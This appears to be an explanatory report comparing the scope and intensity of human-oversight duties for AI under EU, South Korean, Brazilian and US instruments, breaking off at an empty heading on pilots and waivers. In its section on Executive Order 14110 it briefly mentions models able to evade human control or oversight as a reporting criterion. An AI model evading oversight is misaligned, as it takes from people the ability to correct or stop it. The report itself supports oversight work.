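# Which AI Systems Must Have Human Oversight: Universal, Risk-Based and Sector-Specific Rules Compared

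## What human oversight duties require and how their scope is set

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means arrangements that let people understand, monitor, override or stop an AI system. Legislatures, government agencies and professional bodies call for it mainly to catch mistaken or biased outputs before they hurt someone, but they disagree on which systems need it. A recruitment firm that has bought software to rank job applicants, for example, therefore has to find out whether any rule requires a person to oversee it before working out what that person would do.

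Six instruments show most of the range. Two are US guidance documents: the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The others are a series of US executive policies for federal agencies, the EU AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act and a bill before Brazil's Congress.

### What an overseer has to be able to do

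The EU AI Act spells out the overseer's job in some detail. Its Article 14, whose current text appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, applies to "high-risk" AI, the class of systems that carries the Act's main duties. Such a system must reach the organisation that uses it in a form that lets the people overseeing it:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
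- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too much on what an automated system tells them
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt, through a stop button or something similar.

Nothing on that list requires anyone to approve each output. Article 14 requires case-by-case review, in which a person checks every output before it takes effect, only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database. The organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum work. Under system-level oversight, which is looser, people monitor the system as a whole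 and can intervene or stop it, but don't check each output. For example, an engineer might supervise software that balances an electricity grid and be able to switch the grid to manual control.

Much of the literature still uses terms from the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, which distinguish a human in the loop, on the loop and in command. *The International Community's Need for Human Oversight in Artificial Intelligence*, a Michigan Journal of International Law post that predates the AI Act's adoption, relates the terms to timing: a human in the loop oversees every decision cycle, one on the loop oversees the design and then the operation, and one in command oversees the system's overall activity. In-the-loop oversight is roughly case-by-case review, and the other two are forms of system-level oversight.

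At the recruitment firm, case-by-case review would require a recruiter to read every application the software ranked. Under system-level oversight, a manager might check a sample of the rankings each month and suspend the software if they looked wrong. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), a survey of more than 40 regulatory documents, describes a "human oversight paradox" in which legal requirements for human control conflict with the systems' autonomy. This conflict is probably sharpest under case-by-case review, because a system that waits for approval at every step is not operating autonomously. Monitoring with a working stop control preserves much more autonomy.

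### Which systems, and how much oversight

The scope of an oversight duty is the set of AI systems, uses and organisations it applies to. Its intensity is how much oversight it requires. People often confuse the two, partly because discussions of both use the same words. The Michigan Journal of International Law post, for example, discusses which AI needs oversight under one heading, then uses "scope" to mean how oversight should vary with sector and context, which is a matter of intensity.

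Article 6 of the AI Act governs which systems are high-risk, and Article 14 requires oversight measures for those systems "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A firm whose high-risk system has low autonomy therefore has a good argument for lighter measures, but not for being exempt from Article 14.

Under the 2019 guidelines, the less oversight a human can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs, other things being equal. An organisation that reduces human oversight may therefore not save money overall, because it should expect to spend more on other safeguards.

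### Universal, risk-based and sector-specific scope

A rule with universal scope addresses all AI systems, whatever their use or risk. The NIST framework starts from universal scope, and the Blueprint comes close to it. Risk-based scope limits a duty to systems whose use or effects pass a risk threshold. The EU Act, the South Korean Act, Brazil's bill and current US agency policy all work this way. Sector-specific scope limits the duty to a named field, profession or type of decision.

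Brazil has a sector-specific oversight rule for medicine. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), a law firm's review, describes a Federal Council of Medicine resolution that took effect on 26 August 2026. Under the resolution, AI is strictly a support tool, and the physician has final authority over diagnosis, prognosis and treatment, whether or not the software is high-risk.

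Risk-based laws also list sectors, so they are easy to mistake for sectoral rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table* compares the EU and South Korean tests. Broadly, both combine a list of areas with a condition about harm to, or effects on, people's safety or fundamental rights. The EU also has a separate route for AI in products that already need third-party safety assessment. A purely sectoral rule might require oversight of an AI system simply because it is used in schools, but a risk-based rule would also require the condition about harm or effects to be met.

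The Michigan Journal of International Law post makes a case for the simpler approach, arguing that a treaty on human oversight should cover employment, education and law enforcement because EU and US policymakers had both singled out those sectors. Existing agreement is a sensible starting point for a treaty, but it is a weaker guide to where oversight is needed. The proposal omits healthcare, although the post notes that US policy gave it much weight, and although EU law covers many medical systems through product-safety rules.

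An AI rule can apply to a system without requiring human oversight. Brazil's telecoms regulator, Anatel, binds operators to eight AI principles, including reliability, fairness and transparency, but TozziniFreire's list of them does not include human oversight. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Japan's AI Promotion Act does not classify systems by risk, set requirements for high-risk systems or impose penalties.

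### The five variables in a scope test

Drafters can build the test for any kind of scope from five variables: the technology, the field of use, the effect on people, the degree of automation, and who operates the system. Most instruments combine several.

The technology part of the test comes first in practice, because the rest applies only to software that counts as "AI" under a given law. The AI Act's definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, requires a system to infer from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. South Korea's definition refers instead to simulating human cognitive processes such as perception, reasoning and learning, together with autonomous information processing and decision-making. The Blueprint uses the broader term "automated systems". If the recruitment firm's software only adds up points under rules that a person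 wrote, it could fall within the Blueprint but outside both statutes.

Lists of covered fields differ in their details, although field of use looks like the most certain variable because a reader can check a list. The EU's list covers education and vocational training in general, while South Korea's entry on student evaluation covers early childhood, elementary and secondary education. Software that grades university exams therefore fits the EU's heading, but in South Korea it would have to qualify under another entry, such as the one for judgments with a significant impact on a person's rights and obligations.

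Effect on people can mean risk or impact, and these come apart. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. South Korea's test covers systems that may have a significant impact on life, physical safety or fundamental rights, as well as those that pose a risk to them. Consider loan-scoring software that hardly ever makes a mistake. Its risk in the EU sense may be modest, yet it still decides who gets credit, so its impact is large. (The EU lists credit scoring by name, which shows how a list can do work that the general definition would leave uncertain.)

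Some rules depend on the degree of automation and treat a system that decides differently from one that only recommends. Some contain a human-review exemption, which removes a duty or makes it less likely to apply when a person reviews the system's output or makes the final decision, on the reasoning that a person is already in charge. But a reviewer who approves everything can then remove the duty that would have required proper review. Article 14 of the AI Act reflects this concern, as its provision on automation bias specifically mentions systems that provide recommendations for people to act on.

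Scope also depends on who operates the system. A US federal agency that uses AI to decide benefit claims has to follow federal policy on AI, but a private insurer running the same software does not. A company based abroad may still be covered. The amended text of the AI Act in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies to providers established outside the EU if they place systems on the EU market, and South Korea's Act applies to activities abroad that affect its domestic market or users.

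Under the EU Act, an operator's duties also depend on its role. A provider, such as the company that wrote the ranking software, develops an AI system or commissions one, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer, such as the recruitment firm, uses the system in its own work. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

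The distinction between provider and deployer is less clear when a firm pays a contractor to build the software to order. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that the definition of a provider includes those who "have an AI system developed", and that deciding how much control or involvement is enough to qualify takes careful analysis. South Korean law instead distinguishes developers from "AI-using business operators", a category that centres on businesses offering products or services that use AI. A company that only uses a tool internally may not fit this category, although it would be a deployer in the EU.

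### Legal force and status in December 2026

The six instruments differ in force as much as in scope. In the table, OMB stands for the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that sets policy for federal agencies.

| Instrument | Date | Legal force | Whom it binds | Kind of scope | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (US) | October 2022 | Voluntary guidance | Nobody | Near-universal, with stronger safeguards in sensitive domains | Archived document of the Biden administration |
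| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (US) | January 2023 | Voluntary framework | Nobody, though any organisation may adopt it | Universal | Available for voluntary use |
| Executive Order 14110 and its successor, OMB memorandum M-25-21 (US) | October 2023; April 2025 | Executive policy | For oversight duties, federal agencies | Risk-based ("high-impact AI") | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025; the memorandum governs agencies |
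| EU AI Act | In force from August 2024 | Statute | Providers and deployers, among others | Risk-based ("high-risk AI") | In force, but the high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Promulgated January 2025 | Statute | AI business operators | Risk-based ("high-impact AI") | In force since 22 January 2026 |
| Brazil's Bill 2,338/2023 | Senate approval in December 2024 | Bill | Nobody yet; it would bind providers and deployers | Risk-based, with rights for people affected | Before the Chamber of Deputies |

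The two broadest instruments are voluntary, and every binding one narrows its scope. Six cases don't prove a rule, but the pattern makes sense because it is easier to address everybody when nobody faces a penalty. A voluntary instrument can still have consequences, since a customer can make the NIST framework binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

The EU's AI Act is in force, but Article 14 does not yet apply to anyone. The Act's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The date for high-risk AI in regulated products is 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Much commentary from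 before July 2026 still gives the old date.

Of the six, only South Korea's Act and the OMB memorandum impose an oversight duty today, the first on businesses and the second on US agencies. South Korea's Act requires operators to ensure human management and supervision of high-impact AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $21,000, and applies only to certain violations. Fines under the EU Act are much larger, ranging from €7.5 million or 1% of global turnover to €35 million or 7%, depending on the violation.

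Brazil's bill is the least settled of the six. The Senate approved it unanimously on 10 December 2024, and the president of the Chamber of Deputies later agreed a timetable with the bill's rapporteur for a plenary vote on 27 May 2026. TozziniFreire attribute the missed vote to political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the election calendar. By July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). In early November, Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) still described the legislation as a bill in the Chamber. If the Chamber changes the text significantly, the Senate must vote again. Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil's AI Act* warns that even the criteria for classifying risk could change, so a company that classifies its systems under the current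 text may have to reclassify them.

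## The AI Bill of Rights and the NIST framework: starting from all AI systems

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the NIST framework are the two broadest instruments. The Blueprint starts with almost all software, then narrows its scope to systems that could affect people in certain ways. The NIST framework covers every AI system and lets each organisation decide how much oversight to give each one.

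### The Blueprint's two-part test

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) sets out five principles, covering safety, discrimination, privacy, notice and human alternatives. They apply to a system only if it is automated and could "meaningfully impact" people's rights, opportunities, or access to essential resources and services.

The technology test is easy to pass. An automated system is any system, software or process that uses computation to determine outcomes, make or aid decisions, inform how officials carry out a policy, collect data, or otherwise interact with people. The Office covered more than AI because definitions of AI change as the technology does, and because simpler tools can do harm too. A spreadsheet that adds up job applicants' points therefore passes, as does software that only gives advice. The recruitment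 firm couldn't take its ranking tool out of scope by leaving the final choice to a recruiter. The only exclusion is for "passive computing infrastructure", such as web hosting or data storage, that plays no part in decisions and doesn't gather data itself.

The effect test covers civil rights, civil liberties and privacy; equal opportunities in areas such as education, housing, credit and employment; and access to things like healthcare, financial services, safety and government benefits. A potential effect is enough, so nobody has to show that harm is likely. Effects on both individuals and communities count.

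The Blueprint's scope depends heavily on the word "meaningfully", which the document does not define. Its appendix of examples suggests a low threshold. The list includes predictive policing and credit scoring, but also plagiarism detectors, ad targeting, smart home systems, wellness apps, traffic control and the automated home valuations on property websites. These systems are covered only if they could have the required effect, so the developer of a step counter still has to judge whether it could.

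### Whether the Blueprint is universal

The Blueprint covers automated systems, including software simpler than AI, but only if they could meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources or services. It therefore doesn't cover all AI, though people often describe it that way.

The Blueprint's scope depends on a system's effects, with a very low threshold and no closed list of fields. For software that makes decisions about people, this is almost the same as universal scope, because nearly all of it could affect some right or opportunity. The difference is large for industrial software. For example, software that predicts when a bottling machine will need a new part is an automated system, because it aids a decision. But it probably has no meaningful effect on anyone's rights, opportunities or access to services, so the Blueprint does not cover it, though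 a universal rule would.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy also allowed for exceptions. Law enforcement agencies may need to protect rights by means other than the Blueprint's specific principles, and national security and defence work calls for alternative safeguards under existing policies. The list of examples includes real-time facial recognition, but a police force using it could argue that some principles should not apply in full.

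### When the Blueprint calls for a human

The fifth principle, "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback", deals most directly with oversight. It lets people opt out of the automated system, reach a person when something goes wrong and, in sensitive fields, get some human review before a decision takes effect.

The Blueprint says people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human alternative "where appropriate". This depends on what people can reasonably expect in the context, with a focus on keeping services accessible and protecting the public from especially harmful impacts. Sometimes the law requires an alternative, for example as a reasonable accommodation for a disabled person. The Blueprint cites as a cautionary example a Colorado unemployment benefits system that required applicants to verify their identity with a smartphone. It had no readily available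 human alternative, and many people couldn't get their benefits. The wording still leaves organisations a lot of discretion. A music service, for instance, could reasonably decide that it doesn't need to offer a human alternative to automated song selection.

The fallback applies to every system in scope, without that qualifier. People should have timely access to a human who can consider and remedy the problem if the system fails, makes an error, or produces a result they want to contest. The fallback should be proportionate to the system's potential impact, so a lender would need more staff for appeals than the maker of a wellness app. For time-critical systems, such as those that control entry to a building or can withhold wages, a human should be available immediately or, where possible, before the harm occurs. In 2022, at least 24 states already required a similar fallback, a process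 for voters to correct a ballot that signature-matching software had wrongly flagged.

Human review helps only if the reviewer can change the result. The Blueprint describes a hospital patient who went without pain relief because software had confused her medication history with her dog's. She tracked down the explanation, but her doctors were afraid to override the system. The Blueprint therefore asks organisations to make sure that a reviewer's decision takes effect throughout the system and reverses the consequences of the original decision.

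Further safeguards apply in "sensitive domains", which include criminal justice, employment, education, health, family planning and care, and personal finance. The list is open and can change with social norms. Organisations that use automated systems in these fields should:

- tailor the system to its purpose and limit the data it uses
- train the people who interact with it
- give those who oversee it meaningful access, including to source code during legal proceedings
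- have a human consider high-risk decisions before the system acts on them.

Only the last of these is case-by-case review, and it does not cover every output. A system may give people information or a favourable outcome by itself, but it should not intervene directly in high-risk situations, such as sentencing or medical care, without human consideration.

The Blueprint is inconsistent about which decisions need human consideration. The principle refers to "adverse or high-risk decisions", while the detailed guidance mentions only high-risk ones and does not define them. At the recruitment firm, rejecting an applicant is clearly adverse but only arguably high-risk. A cautious firm would follow the wider wording and have a recruiter consider each rejection. Letting the software advance strong candidates by itself is less safe than it looks, because moving one applicant up a ranking moves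 another down.

Much of this oversight starts when someone complains, whereas Article 14 of the EU AI Act equips the person monitoring the system to oversee it. People can complain only if they know that software affected their case, so the fallback relies heavily on the Blueprint's separate principle of notice and explanation.

### NIST's framework: any AI system, but by choice

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) covers any engineered or machine-based system that can, for given objectives, generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. It does not include an effect test, so it covers the bottling-machine software. It may also cover the points-adding spreadsheet, because NIST's definition, unlike the EU's, does not require the system to infer how to produce its output.

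In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to produce the framework, which NIST designed for voluntary use by organisations of any size in any sector. Its core has four functions: govern (set policies across the organisation), map (establish the context and risks of a system), measure and manage. Each function has numbered outcomes, several of which concern human oversight. The table lists these, paraphrased from NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), with an example of what each might look like at the recruitment firm.

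| Outcome | What the organisation should have in place | At the recruitment firm |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 3.2 | Policies that define and separate people's roles in working with AI and overseeing it | A policy naming who uses the rankings and who checks them |
| MAP 2.2 | Documentation of the system's knowledge limits and of how people may use and oversee its output | A warning that the software handles career breaks badly |
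| MAP 3.5 | Oversight processes that it has defined, assessed and documented in line with its own policies | A written procedure for sampling rankings each month |
| MEASURE 3.3 | Ways for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal outcomes | A contact for applicants who want a second look |
| MANAGE 2.4 | Mechanisms and assigned responsibilities for superseding, disengaging or deactivating a system that departs from its intended use | A manager with the authority and the means to switch the ranking off |
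| MANAGE 4.1 | Monitoring after deployment, including appeal and override | A log of appeals and of rankings that recruiters overruled |

These outcomes largely overlap with Article 14, including on the ability to override or stop the system, but they are much less demanding. A firm could meet GOVERN 3.2 with a clear policy that gives one person an hour a month to check the rankings. NIST also says that the framework is not a checklist and that some organisations may choose only some of the outcomes.

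### How risk tolerance decides the amount of oversight

Under the NIST framework, an organisation's own policies determine how much oversight a system gets. MAP 3.5 refers to the policies set under the govern function, where GOVERN 1.3 has the organisation base its level of risk management on its risk tolerance. NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives, and does not prescribe a level. In practice, an organisation decides how much risk it will accept, records that decision (MAP 1.5), assesses the system, and chooses enough oversight to keep the risk within that limit.

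Suppose two recruitment firms buy the same ranking software. The first recruits nurses for understaffed hospitals and considers it unacceptable to wrongly reject a qualified nurse, so a recruiter reads every application the software ranks low. The second fills short-term warehouse jobs, tolerates more mistakes and checks fifty rankings a month. Both could accurately say they follow the NIST framework, although a person would read a rejected application at the first firm and probably not at the second.

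This discretion has limits. An organisation should follow any existing legal, regulatory or professional rules on risk that apply to it, and set its own "reasonable" tolerance only where no such guidelines exist. If a system presents an unacceptable risk, for example because severe harm is already occurring, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risk. But where no outside rule applies, the organisation itself judges whether a risk is unacceptable.

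The framework's appendix on human-AI interaction describes arrangements ranging from fully autonomous to fully manual. Some systems "may not require human oversight", such as models that improve video compression, while others may specifically require it. The appendix also treats the effect of oversight as an open research question, particularly how far people have the power and the incentive to challenge an AI system's output. It suggests collecting data on how often people overrule deployed systems, and why.

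### A low-risk system: video compression

NIST does not work through its compression example. A streaming company, for instance, might use a model to shrink film files before sending them to viewers. The model generates outputs that influence a virtual environment, so it is an AI system and the framework addresses it.

The company then maps the context. The model trains on films and handles no personal data, and its most likely failure is a blurred scene. NIST suggests that systems may deserve lower initial priority if they interact only with other computer systems and learn from non-sensitive data, which roughly describes this model. The company decides that it can tolerate an occasional blurred scene and records that nobody needs to review the compressed files.

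If the company has adopted MANAGE 2.4, someone should still be able to turn the model off and go back to the old compression method, which is a light form of system-level oversight. A company that adopts every outcome therefore has some human oversight even here, while one that adopts only some of them could have none.

The answer might change if a police force used the same model to store body-camera footage, because compression could smear a face or number plate that matters in a trial. NIST ties its low-risk finding to "a specific context" and warns that even systems with no direct human contact can have downstream safety or social implications. The police force would need to assess the model again, and would probably want a person to compare compressed samples with the originals before deleting any footage.

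The Blueprint reaches a similar result through its scope. Film compression probably has no meaningful effect on anyone's rights, which would put it out of scope. Evidence compression is probably in scope, and in a sensitive domain. The NIST framework covers the system in both uses, and only the amount of oversight changes.

### What has happened since January 2025

Neither document was ever legally binding, so their legal status did not change when President Trump took office. The Blueprint, now archived, had always relied on others to put it into practice. According to Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022), senior officials expected enforcement sector by sector, with the health department focusing on AI in healthcare, for example, and the housing department investigating algorithmic discrimination in housing prices. That plan depended on an administration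 that wanted to carry it out. Federal agencies now follow a separate, binding policy for their own use of AI.

The NIST framework remains in place, but NIST is revising it. According to a notice on NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST's topic page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed the framework when NIST updated the page on 30 September 2026, so version 1.0 still appears to be the text to use.

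None of the subjects to be removed affects which systems the framework covers. The revision could still affect the oversight provision, GOVERN 3.2, by accident, because it sits under a heading about workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. The provision mentions none of these, so NIST could give it a new heading. Organisations that cite GOVERN 3.2 by number in policies or contracts should check the reference when the new version appears.

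NIST also publishes profiles, which adapt the framework to a particular sector or technology. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists a generative AI profile from July 2024 and an April 2026 concept note for a critical infrastructure profile. The concept note, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), gives examples of trustworthy systems, including optimisation software that alerts human supervisors when conditions deteriorate and compliance monitoring with a human in the loop. NIST is only starting work on this profile, so operators of power grids or water systems cannot yet use it to decide how much oversight they need. A separate Cyber AI Profile, on which NIST took comments until 30 January 2026, belongs to the agency's Cybersecurity Framework rather than the AI framework.

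A hearing charter from the House Science Committee (2026) still describes the framework as voluntary, but state law can attach legal consequences to following it. For instance, a legislature could let a company defend itself against a penalty by showing that it followed the framework. A company that operates in Texas or Colorado has reason to check whether the state's AI legislation includes such a provision before treating the framework as optional.

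### Universal scope without compulsion

For an organisation that adopts the NIST framework, universal scope mostly means having to consider every AI system it has. GOVERN 1.6 calls for a way to inventory them. The recruitment firm might never have thought of overseeing its interview-scheduling software, but it would now have to list it and could then record why it needs little attention. This takes little effort for most systems, and it may reveal one that the firm had misjudged.

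Both documents offer much less to the people affected by AI decisions. A rejected job applicant cannot use either one to make the firm have a recruiter review the decision. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy expressly said that the AI Bill of Rights creates no legal right, and firms can choose whether to set up the appeal process described in NIST's framework.

The organisations that volunteer are also likely to be the more careful ones. Axios described an industry split between companies that said they wanted to develop AI responsibly and others that wanted to move as fast as possible whatever the problems, and concluded that the second group made voluntary guard rails effectively unworkable. That is probably too sweeping, because a large customer can require the NIST framework in a contract. Without such pressure, though, the systems that most need oversight may well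 belong to organisations that are reluctant to provide it.

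## US executive orders and federal agencies: deciding what is high-impact

The Blueprint and the NIST framework are voluntary, but since 2024 the White House has made parts of both mandatory for federal agencies' own AI. President Biden began this process with Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order, but current policy still requires agencies to provide human oversight for one class of AI, called "high-impact".

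### Executive Order 14110: oversight sector by sector

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) calls for human oversight or review in five places, each time by instructing a federal department or office to write a document. It contains no general duty to oversee AI.

| Field | Who had to act | What they had to write | What it had to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits that states and localities run for the health department | Secretary of Health and Human Services | A plan, within 180 days | Discretion for expert staff, and appeals of denials to human reviewers |
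| Benefits that states and others run for the agriculture department | Secretary of Agriculture | Guidance, within 180 days | When applicants can appeal to a human reviewer and get help from a person |
| Healthcare | A new health department task force | A strategic plan, within a year of its creation | Appropriate human oversight of how people apply AI output |
| Education | Secretary of Education | A toolkit for education leaders, within a year | Appropriate human review of AI decisions |
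| Federal agencies' own AI | Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | Guidance, within 150 days | Human consideration and remedies for adverse decisions, where appropriate |

A hospital or school therefore had no new oversight duty when Biden signed the order, and any duty would come from whatever the departments wrote later. This approach also left a gap in criminal justice. The order asked the Attorney General to report on AI in sentencing, parole and policing and to recommend safeguards, but it didn't mention human review for these uses, although the Blueprint had used sentencing as an example of a decision that needs it.

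The order did lead to one duty for private companies. The Commerce Department had to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training, security and safety tests. The ability to evade "human control or oversight" was one of the dangers that could bring a model into this group, but developers didn't have to arrange for anyone to oversee the model in use.

### M-24-10: rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI

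The last instruction in the table had the most force, because OMB can set binding policy for agencies. It did so in March 2024 with memorandum M-24-10. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defined two classes:

- **Rights-impacting AI** produces output that serves as a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or organisation. The decision must have a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on their civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical government services.
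- **Safety-impacting AI** produces output that leads directly to an action, or serves as a principal basis for a decision, with the potential to significantly affect the safety of people, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

The first class's list of effects comes from the Blueprint, but the class is much narrower because the Blueprint also covers software that only contributes to a decision. To make classification easier, OMB listed 14 kinds of use that it presumed to be safety-impacting and 14 that it presumed to be rights-impacting, with medical diagnosis on both lists.

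For both classes, agencies had to identify the decisions that AI could not make without additional human oversight. They had further duties for rights-impacting AI, such as telling people about adverse decisions and, where practicable, letting them opt out in favour of a human. Axios' *White House releases AI guidance for agencies* (2024) gives the example of opting out of facial recognition at airport security. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply or stop using the AI, unless they obtained an extension or waiver.

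### Revocation and replacement

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which ordered an immediate review of all policies and other agency actions taken under the old order, according to the text on GovInfo. M-24-10 remained in effect until 3 April 2025, when OMB rescinded it and replaced it with M-25-21. The AI in Government Act of 2020 had required OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, which helps explain why OMB replaced the memo instead of only withdrawing it.

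M-25-21 doesn't replace the order's other four instructions, because it covers only federal agencies, and states and localities run many of the benefit programmes that the order was meant to reach. A person whose state uses software to refuse food assistance therefore can't normally rely on M-25-21 to get a human reviewer, though state law or the programme's own rules may provide one.

### Which agencies and which AI M-25-21 covers

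OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) applies to almost the whole executive branch, including the military departments, government corporations and independent regulators. The main exceptions are the Government Accountability Office, the Federal Election Commission, and government facilities that contractors operate, such as some defence research laboratories. The memo also covers intelligence agencies, but OMB only encourages them to follow its rules on high-impact AI.

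The memo covers any new or existing AI that an agency, or someone acting on its behalf, develops, uses or acquires. This includes even simple machine learning models, but not software that only follows rules written by people, such as a spreadsheet that adds up points. The memo also excludes research that isn't aimed at a particular agency application, and an agency's examination of a company's AI as part of an enforcement case. It does apply if the agency uses AI to carry out the enforcement.

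AI is also out of scope while it is a component of a national security system, a legal category of government information systems. Other policies govern these systems, such as the Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons. The Defense Department itself is a covered agency, so AI that it uses outside these systems, perhaps to screen civilian job applicants, can still be high-impact.

### What "principal basis" means

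AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on at least one of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
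- strategic assets or resources, including high-value property and classified information.

OMB doesn't define "principal basis", but it writes "a principal basis" rather than "the principal basis", so a decision can presumably have more than one. A risk score could therefore qualify even if an official gives equal weight to an interview. OMB also states that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But according to a footnote, AI can be part of a decision process in a high-impact field without being high-impact, if its output isn't actually a principal basis for the decision.

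Suppose an agency uses three programs to handle disability claims. The first transcribes phone calls and is probably not high-impact, because an official reads the whole file before deciding the claim. The second recommends approval or refusal and is clearly high-impact, because officials nearly always follow it. The third flags suspicious claims for investigation. Its flag may not be a principal basis for an eventual refusal, because the investigator gathers new evidence. But if the agency stops payments during the investigation, the flag is a principal basis for stopping them, and that decision has a significant effect of its own.

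The phrase matters a great deal in federal hiring. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the Office of Personnel Management advised in August 2026 that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the class that needs more risk management. That advice is reasonable for software that summarises a CV for a manager who will read the CV anyway, but much harder to defend for ranking software like the recruitment firm's. If a manager interviews only the top 20 of 500 applicants, the ranking is a principal basis for rejecting the other 480, whoever makes the final choice.

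### The uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact

M-25-21 has a single list of 15 categories, which the table groups by field. The list is not exhaustive, so an agency still has to apply the definition to anything that isn't on it.

| Field | Uses presumed high-impact |
|---|---|
| Physical safety | Safety-critical functions of infrastructure, emergency services, food safety and traffic control; robots, vehicles and industrial equipment that could seriously injure people; attack or active defence that could do so; hazardous chemicals and biological agents; design, construction or testing of things whose failure would be dangerous |
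| Health | Medical functions of devices; diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment; allocation of care under public insurance; control of health insurance costs and underwriting |
| Security and trade | Access to government facilities and their security; decisions on sanctions, export controls and similar restrictions |
| Speech | Blocking, removing, hiding or limiting the reach of protected speech |
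| Policing and biometrics | Risk assessments, suspect identification, crime forecasting, tracking, sentencing, bail and parole, among others; searching for a match among many people in public spaces |
| Immigration | Risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking entry or residence |
| Public services | Applications for critical services and benefits, including loans and public housing; continued eligibility; fraud detection; penalties |
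| Federal employment | Pre-employment screening, hiring, pay, promotion, performance management, discipline and dismissal |
| Translation | Translation where responses are legally binding or the exchange directly informs an agency decision |

An agency can rebut the presumption that a listed use is high-impact if an "appropriate agency official" decides that the use doesn't meet the definition and notifies the agency's chief AI officer in writing. The chief AI officer doesn't have to approve the decision but can overrule it at any time. The agency must also publish a summary of each decision and its justification, as far as law and government-wide policy allow.

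Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could make this decision, and only after a documented risk assessment of the particular system and its context. The current memo tells agencies to let officials accept risk at "the lowest appropriate level" and encourages them to choose people accountable for what the AI is meant to achieve. These officials know the system well, but they also have a reason to want it running soon.

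The trigger for the presumption has changed too. M-24-10 presumed a listed use to be covered if the AI controlled or "significantly influence[d]" the outcome, while M-25-21 refers to AI that serves as a principal basis for the decision. An agency whose AI falls short of the new trigger still seems to need a written record, because M-25-21 separately requires written notice for uses "in these categories" that don't meet the definition. The agency could argue that it needs no record because the presumption never applied, but a cautious agency would write the notice.

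### What agencies must do for high-impact AI

OMB sets seven minimum practices. Three of them are testing before deployment, an impact assessment with an independent reviewer from inside the agency, and an opportunity for users and the public to give feedback where appropriate. The other four involve people directly in watching over the system:

- **Monitoring.** Agencies must test the AI and have people review it periodically, where feasible, to find problems with performance, security or legal rights.
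- **Training.** Operators need sufficient, periodic training, assessment and oversight so that they can interpret the output, act on it and manage the risks. The training should be specific to the system.
- **Oversight and fail-safes.** Agencies must arrange for people to oversee the AI, intervene when necessary and answer for the results, in a way that is "suitable for high-impact use cases". The AI must also have a fail-safe to keep the risk of serious harm as low as possible, where this is workable and fits the way the agency already operates.
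- **Appeals.** People affected by AI-enabled decisions must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal negative impacts, when appropriate. An agency can extend an existing appeals process to cover them.

These rules don't require a person to check every output. OMB gives the example of an automatic safety mechanism that has to act immediately to prevent harm, and so can't wait for a person's approval. The agency still has to decide who oversees the mechanism and who is accountable for it.

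The word "suitable" leaves each agency to choose between case-by-case review and system-level oversight. M-25-21 is much less specific here than Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which sets out what the overseer must be able to do. An agency could probably justify monthly sampling for software that sorts enquiries, but not for software that recommends deportation. The memo doesn't specify when sampling stops being enough.

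### Pilots, waivers and systems that don't comply

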